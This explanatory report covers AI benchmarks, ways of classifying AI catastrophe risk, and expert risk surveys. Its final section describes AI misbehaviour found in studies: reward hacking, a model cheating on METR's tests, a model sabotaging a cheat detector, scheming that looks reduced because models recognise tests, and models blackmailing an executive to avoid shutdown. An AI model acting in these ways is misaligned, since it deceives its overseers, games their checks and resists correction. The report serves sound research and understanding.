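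Even the larger set of tasks soon became too easy. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so the results of a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

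Long tasks are also hard to time. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, notes that human testers who hadn't finished after eight hours were counted as failing. Nobody can time a 16-hour task that way, and where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Counting only successes could make hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the slowest people drop out of the average. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because the testers lack the background knowledge that someone who did such work every day would have.

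Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that METR's data file still used the second set on 6 October 2026. METR's horizons therefore can't be used to measure how much further the newest models have got, but they do support a fast trend up to that point. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

A time horizon is an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

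The figures also cover only a narrow kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's worth of programming might fail at a task in another field that takes a person a few minutes.

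### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, rather than on tidy test tasks. The agents get the same instructions and files as the freelancers. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from the freelance platform Upwork. They took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $633. Many involve design, such as making a 3D model and product animations for a pair of earbuds.

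Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched their index of digital labor automation in October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best result of 15.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

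Some of the rise probably comes from giving the agents more resources. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The spending limit also rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with several of these improvements already in place, so much of the later gain is likely to come from better models.

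AI does far better on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average (*GDPval*, 2025). A typical task might be to prepare a medical equipment supplier's price quotation or a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and there is no fixed top mark, so in principle a model can do better than the professional. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, up from 74% for its best model in February 2026. These are OpenAI's figures for its own models, though it also reported 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

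The benchmarks differ in much more than task length. Brand and Burnham compare them with Mercor's APEX-Agents, which tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take people only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best score on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. GDPval supplies only the material a task needs, while APEX-Agents mixes that material with duplicate files and other clients' unfinished projects. The creators of APEX-Agents also tuned its tasks to be hard for AI.

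In the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take humans longer. An agent may create digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, then fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. METR's curve relies on longer tasks being harder, which holds for software but not for these projects.

A file's appearance may also affect the judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that in GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time on plain text but 48% on presentations. OpenAI gave no reason. The model may have been worse at writing, or good formatting may have made ordinary work look better than it was.

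A more capable model can also do worse at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs a version of GDPval that compares models with each other rather than with human work. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it led on several other tests. On the usual Elo scale, that means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may have stopped too soon, so its lower score may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability.

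### Why high scores don't translate directly into useful work

Getting a task right half the time is rarely good enough at work. Opus 4.5 could do tasks of almost five hours at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If a job has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and any mistake spoils the result, the whole job succeeds only about a third of the time. Agents can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, but the Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

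Somebody therefore has to check the AI's work. Suppose a person gives a task to an AI, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. On average, she saves time only if the AI's success rate multiplied by the hours the task would take her is greater than the hours she spends checking. For a seven-hour task and a success rate of 85%, she saves time if checking takes less than about six hours. For an average Remote Labor Index project, which would take her 29 hours and has a success rate of 15.8%, checking has to take less than about 4.6 hours. She would do much better if she knew in advance which projects suited AI.

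Checking AI's work isn't always easy either. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone had to open the model in the right program to find this out.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to match the pass rate that human evaluators gave earlier models, about 3%, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. It passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but a company that relied on it to approve work would accept a lot of bad work.

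Another obstacle is that employees rely on knowledge that isn't in their instructions. When METR describes a task as taking two hours, it means two hours for a new hire or an outside contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval gives the model one attempt, so it can't capture work that improves over several drafts or requires someone to build up an understanding of the situation. Real clients change their minds, and often don't know what they want until they see a version they dislike. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores on these benchmarks would not mean full automation of the jobs. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

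Missing context may not always hold AI back, since a company could give an agent access to years of messages and documents. Some newer tests also give models more context. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, uses projects that would last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on this test, but the scores only compare models with one another, so they can't show how close either model is to a competent person.

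These measurements mostly leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index excludes it, along with projects that require direct contact with clients or can be judged only after a long time. GDPval covers mainly office occupations. Artificial Analysis tested language models on real robot arms in October 2026, and in November it introduced a test in which they control a simulated humanoid robot in household and industrial tasks. Poor results with robots don't necessarily disprove a claim about intellectual work, but an AI scientist that can't run its own experiments still needs people or other machines to run them.

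The human baselines also differ. ARC Prize's comes from the general public, METR's from professionals new to the task, and the Remote Labor Index's from the freelancer hired for the job. None comes from the best people in a field or from a good team using AI, so a model could match all of them and still be well short of superintelligence.

### Forecasts of different things

The simplest forecast extends METR's trend. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly 3.4 doublings beyond a 16-hour horizon. Models would reach a one-month horizon in about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in about 14 months if it doubles every four. But this forecast would cover only self-contained software tasks that a newcomer could take on, at a 50% success rate. It wouldn't predict when a model could replace an experienced engineer, let alone a lawyer or a general.

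*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the research group AI Futures, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence later that year. In December 2025 the group moved automated coding into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. The revision predates Mythos Preview and Astra, so it doesn't account for the fastest results described above.

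Forecasters have also been too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning, which makes long problems much harder. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it did so well on their tasks that the estimate is rough. Within months, progress on this one measure was years ahead of their forecast.

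Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions of it. 80,000 Hours thinks it "surprisingly plausible" that AGI will arrive within a decade, and counts a system as AGI if it can compete with people on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones, which is a much easier standard to meet. ARC Prize's definition is stricter in a different way, because it excludes a system that can do every existing job but needs far more practice than a person to learn a new one.

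Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for an even chance was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The 69-year gap therefore can't come from a real difference in difficulty, and it is a good reason not to put much weight on either date.

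Forecasts can also differ in the probability attached to their dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. That describes how early it could happen, while the surveys by AI Impacts asked when it becomes as likely as not. Someone who sees a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of it arriving by 2040 could truthfully give either year, depending on the question.

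## What separates accidental from deliberate risk

Two questions help to tell accidental risk from deliberate risk. Did the system do what its operator intended, and did the operator intend the harm? The operator is whoever puts the system to use, whether that is a company, an army or one person with a laptop. The answers give four cases:

| | Operator intended the harm | Operator did not intend the harm |
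|---|---|---|
| **System did what the operator intended** | Terrorists ask an AI to design a more contagious virus, and it does | A navy's AI finds a rival's hidden submarines, and the rival strikes first for fear of losing them |
| **System did something else** | A would-be dictator builds an AI to seize power, and it pursues a different goal | An AI tampers with the sensor that reports its reward, then resists shutdown |

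The virus is misuse, and the tampered sensor, Karnofsky's example, is an accident. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, raised the case of the failed dictator in a reply to Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Bensinger counted it as an accident, because it doesn't matter what people want to do with an AI if they can't get it to do it. That makes sense for predicting how the disaster would unfold, but less sense for preventing one, since keeping the dictator away from the technology would also have worked.

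The submarines are the awkward case. The system worked, someone chose to use it, and nobody wanted the result.

The same event can be deliberate for one party and accidental for another. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests about weapons, and a terrorist tricks it into helping. The terrorist has misused the chatbot, while the company's safeguard has failed. People who cause harm without intending it also differ: some could not have foreseen it, some were careless, and some knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Someone may also intend some harm but not all of it. A general who orders an attack intends to kill people, though probably not to end civilisation. For severe risk, the distinction depends on whether the operator intended the catastrophe.

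### Why war is usually the awkward case

Most of the ways AI might lead to war between great powers resemble the submarine example. An AI that is good at hacking gives each government a reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis begins. A rival that discovers the intrusion may not be able to tell whether it is a precaution or preparation for an attack. Or a government that expects a rival's AI to leave it weaker in a few years may decide to fight while it can still win.

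Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme version in the same discussion as Bensinger. In it, two countries at war each have an AGI. The generals on both sides tell theirs to win, accepting that it will kill enemy citizens and bystanders, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes counts this as neither an accident nor misuse, since each AGI did what its owners wanted and neither side was necessarily a "bad actor".

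Some wars would count as misuse or accidents. A government that uses AI weapons to exterminate a neighbour is misusing them, and a war that starts because a warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile starts with an accident. But a false alarm is much more dangerous if both sides already fear a first strike, so the malfunction may only partly explain the war.

### The last step in the chain

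Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who sort risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, which is the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The obvious remedies are then to punish the person, restrict the technology or hire more careful engineers. Each is meant to prevent the harm by changing how one person or group behaves.

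Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that would leave the risk about the same in many situations, because the pressures would remain. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They call this a structural perspective.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as a historical example. European armies relied on railways with interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, the war came largely from defensive decisions made under uncertainty, and the railways helped to cause and widen it. The railways worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them for this to happen. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an illustration than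 as evidence.

On this account, technology changed the pressures on governments in 1914. Existing pressures can also affect how people build technology, as the other example shows. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

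The crash shows how much the four-case test depends on where the system begins and ends. The car failed as a machine for driving safely, which makes the death an accident. But it did what the engineers had configured it to do, and judged that way, the death looks more like the submarine case.

Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change such pressures by making unsafe products illegal or expensive, but no comparable body has authority over countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". If an adversary took the same position, suspicion alone could lead both sides to pursue them.

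A weakness of the argument is that almost any disaster has structural causes if one looks back far enough. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose considering structure alongside accidents and misuse, so there may be no clear answer to what share of the risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much the incentives contributed to a particular risk, and how much changing them would help.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

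David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, goes further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and he wants people to stop dividing it into accidents and misuse. He thinks calling a disaster an "accident" excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger, because the word suggests nobody could have predicted it. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Krueger instead expects somewhat selfish people to accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

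Several people replied that "accident" doesn't mean nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

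Byrnes defended the distinction for a different reason. When he tells people that an AGI might kill everyone, they tend to assume he means that somebody would use it to do that, because the alternative sounds like science fiction. He says they can keep assuming this even after he has corrected them 25 times. He therefore wants a way to say that the people who turned the system on "didn't want that to happen", and is willing to use a word other than "accident".

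Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. He also doubted that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is as clear as Byrnes thinks. Nobody can list everything they want a system to avoid, so their intentions may not determine whether a given outcome was intended. Byrnes accepted that there are unclear cases but thought they were rare. He argued that an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers never wanted.

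Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" suggests, and by the end Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover all the ways AGI could be catastrophic. But he still seems right on the main point, that whether better alignment would have helped depends on whether the system did what its operator wanted. Better alignment would have stopped the AI from tampering with its sensor, but it would not have helped with the submarines. Who deserves blame and why they took the risk are separate questions, and Krueger is right that the word "accident" makes them easy to forget.

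### Other ways to sort the risks

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues sorted catastrophic AI risks by cause into four groups instead of two. Intentional causes are malicious uses, and environmental causes are the pressures of an AI race. Accidental causes are failures in the organisations that build and run AI, and internal causes are AI systems that pursue goals of their own. One advantage is that the scheme separates a laboratory that lets a dangerous model leak from a model with the wrong goals. It also covers competition between states.

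Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment differs from a mistake in that the AI knows it is acting against its developer's wishes. Whether it knows can be very hard to establish, but this matters because an AI that knows its developer would object has a reason to hide what it is doing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts misalignment and mistakes together under malfunctions, and its other two groups roughly match DeepMind's misuse and structural risks.

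*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions and traces a pathway to the harm. This suits disasters with several causes better than a single list in which each disaster belongs to one group. In the Uber crash, for example, competition was one step and a disabled brake was another.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies AI risks by how the catastrophe happens, regardless of intent. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Some of these smaller harms might be deliberate, such as cyberattacks, while others are accidents or side effects.

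Gradual disempowerment, an idea from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, doesn't fit well under either accidental harm or conflict between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that the risks "may emerge from complex interactions between multiple societal systems", each of which moves away from human control. For example, companies replace staff with AI, governments rely on it for advice and administration, and people get more of their news and companionship from it. This could happen even if every AI system does what its operator wants and nobody attacks anyone.

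*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument for why AI that outperforms humans could be dangerous. Power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. If AI could do what these people do, their refusal would matter much less.

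A slow loss of control might leave time to notice and reverse it, but only if people acted while they still had influence, when many of them might be enjoying cheaper goods and better services. A company that kept its human staff might also lose to one that didn't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the top misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow harms to society. That is one person's opinion, and the argument still lacks a good estimate of how likely a slow loss of control is or when it would become irreversible.

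### Terrorism and seizures of power

Actors other than states could also do severe harm deliberately. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, uses "misuse" for every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than from autonomous AI, including war. It is especially worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks in the near term, because much of the work can be done in software, the damage could be very large, and AI makes these capabilities easier to acquire.

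Terrorism is easier to classify than war because terrorists intend the harm, but it is harder to deter. A government has a strong reason to avoid a nuclear exchange because it could lose its own cities, while a small group that wants mass death may not care about retaliation. Such a group usually has far less money and expertise than a state, so it matters a great deal how much AI helps people without training.

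A small group might also use AI to take power. Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A group inside a company or government that controlled enough capable AI systems might need far fewer of these people. Better alignment could make this easier by giving the group systems it could trust. Bensinger thinks global totalitarianism would be a small but real risk even if researchers solved alignment. He sees a larger risk that developers who are too confident in their own values will damage humanity's long-term prospects without becoming totalitarian.

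The group might believe that its rule would be good for everyone, in which case it intends to seize power but not to do harm. A seizure of power that creates a dictatorship in one country is terrible, but it counts as severe here only if the dictatorship spreads across the world or becomes impossible to remove.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Their most common concerns were concentration of power and rapid AI progress out of public view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on forecasts from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian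 by 2040.

### How experts divide the risk

The best-known estimates of severe risk don't separate accidents from conflict. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, explicitly combines model failure with something going wrong among "people, organizations, nation states".

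The clearest attempt to divide the risk is a survey by Sam Clarke and colleagues from August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

- a single hostile superintelligence that takes over the world
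- many AI systems that learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about
- a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without AI
- deliberate misuse outside such a war
- anything else

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "anything else" was 20%. War was therefore rated about as likely as a takeover by a single superintelligence, which has received far more attention. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves go wrong, which suggests that these researchers consider the accidental route considerably more likely than war.

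The researchers disagreed, even though the medians were similar. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is also more than six years old, and its respondents had chosen to work on these risks.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argued that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to dangers other than misaligned AI. It splits the risk more evenly, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, with half from loss of control and half from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. The equal split reflects a judgement that the two kinds of catastrophe are about equally likely to be existential, which others could easily dispute.

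Saeri and colleagues collected newer estimates of more specific risks from 272 experts, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts could see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, if nobody took additional precautions, at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers or states, and about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

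These figures are not shares of one total, because the categories overlap and each expert rated only the areas they knew. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, which is a much lower bar than the one for severe risk in this report.

The figures also can't show whether accidents or war are more likely. Saeri and colleagues defined competition as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so that category mainly describes a cause of accidents. Their category for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to one person misusing a commercial product. A war that began because AI had undermined deterrence would not clearly belong in either category.

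The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. An event that kills 50 people may have little in common with one that threatens civilisation, so this ranking may not apply to severe risk.

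The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the other dangers as largely separate from AI. If a nuclear war broke out in 2060 after an AI had found one side's submarines, the first group would probably count it as an AI catastrophe, while some of the second might count it only as a nuclear war.

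## How AI systems come to do what nobody intended

An AI system may fail because it can't do the task, because its makers rewarded the wrong thing, because it learned the wrong lesson from the right reward, or because it learned to hide what it does from the people checking it. These failures differ in how much information the system has about the gap between its behaviour and its makers' wishes. A spam filter that misses a new scam has none, while an agent that fakes a log entry because a checker will read the log is using that information.

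### Mistakes and badly chosen rewards

Plain mistakes come from gaps in training. Developers train a model by rewarding answers that match their examples, and the model then does well on similar cases and unpredictably on others. Tests miss many of these mistakes because test cases tend to resemble the training examples and because some mistakes are rare. If a model makes a disastrous mistake on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company that ran the model on a million tasks a day would get about 100 such mistakes. Better models usually make fewer mistakes, so these should become less common as AI improves, unless people respond by trusting AI with much more.

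More ability doesn't help in the same way with specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective without doing what its developers intended. Developers supply a task and a scoring rule, and training rewards a high score however the model gets it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

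Modern agents do the same in more complicated settings, where people usually call it reward hacking. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it gained access to the original and submitted a copy. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent got its reward, and training made that behaviour more likely.

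In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site that had no setting for the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. Neither agent had to want to break rules for this to happen. Each tried many things, and the scoring rule didn't distinguish the acceptable ones from the rest.

Testing often misses this because it uses the same kind of score as training. Anyone who looked only at the boat's points would have thought it raced very well. The boundary between cheating and legitimate work is also hard to draw in advance. OpenAI found that most cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in older versions of files, although a programmer who finds a ready-made solution online has usually done her job well.

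### How much a flawed measure misleads

Some arithmetic shows how far a score can differ from what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the model's true value plus an independent error. The true values and the errors each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one.

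The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error have equal spread, so each accounts for half of a score on average, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.3.

The developer who believes the score will think the model is twice as good as it is. Choosing by score was still worthwhile, because a model picked at random has an expected value of zero and even choosing by a perfect measure would have yielded only about 3.24. Searching more candidates also helps. With a million, the winner scores about 6.9 and has an expected true value of about 3.4.

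This fairly comforting result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes enormous errors almost impossible. The result can be completely different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are rare but not negligible. Suppose true values stay as they were, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is one in *x*, for any *x* above one. About one candidate in a thousand then has an error above 1,000, while hardly any has a true value above four. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error. It will probably score more than 1,000, but its expected true value is very nearly zero, the same as for a random pick. Searching a million candidates would greatly increase the winner's score but leave its expected true value near zero.

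If true values were heavy-tailed too, harder selection could still improve results. Real scores also usually have a maximum, which limits their errors. But an attempt that gets full marks for no work will still outscore most others, and one way of tampering with a scorer may earn full marks on every task. The outcome can also be worse than nothing if the behaviour that earns a falsely high score does damage. Training also changes the options it selects from, because it moves the model toward whatever scored well before. Once training finds an error in the scoring, it can therefore make the behaviour that exploits it common.

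When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

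The result depends on how METR treats those attempts. If it counts them as failures, as it normally does, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate isn't due to the model alone.

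### The wrong lesson from the right reward

Even with a perfect scoring rule, a system can learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since it came only from the coin, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward.

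More testing of the same kind would never have revealed the difference, because both goals produce the same behaviour whenever the coin is on the right. Somebody has to think of moving the coin, which is easy in a simple game. But a general-purpose model may have learned any of a huge number of goals that fitted its training, and nobody can list them all.

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, tests began to show more misbehaviour of quite different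 kinds, which nobody had trained it to do.

When the researchers asked the model simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while having other goals. When they had it work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts so that the code would detect less. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent, so a company that tested it mainly by chatting with it could have been badly misled.

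One of the most effective remedies was simply to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had been learning something like "I am the sort of system that breaks rules", and that permission changed what it learned. The experiment does not show how often this would happen without the researchers' involvement, since they taught the model about cheats and chose tasks where cheating would work.

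### Hiding from evaluators

The most worrying failure is scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish the capability to scheme from the propensity to do it. A model that deceives people when told to has the capability, but this doesn't show that it would deceive them unasked.

Training could teach a model to conceal misbehaviour even if nobody means to reward concealment. Suppose developers penalise any misbehaviour they detect. A model that stops misbehaving and a model that misbehaves undetected both avoid the penalty, so training rewards them equally, and the developers can't tell them apart.

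Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they taught two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against such actions before responding, then tried them on 26 kinds of test unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

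But after the training, the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen this awareness, covert actions became rarer, and when they weakened it, covert actions became more common. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests better, and nobody knows how much of it would persist in ordinary use.

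Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", also from 2025, had a similar problem. It gave models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In the case VentureBeat describes, Claude read that an executive was having an affair and that the company would shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude wrote to him, threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", models could kill the executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

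Anthropic also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This seems to count against the explanation that the model was playing along with what it recognised as a story. But the researchers didn't control what the model concluded, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

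Much of the evidence about concealment comes from reading a model's written reasoning, which is useful but doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer but acknowledged the hint in their reasoning only 20% to 30% of the time. Another study found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to leave the cheating out of their reasoning.

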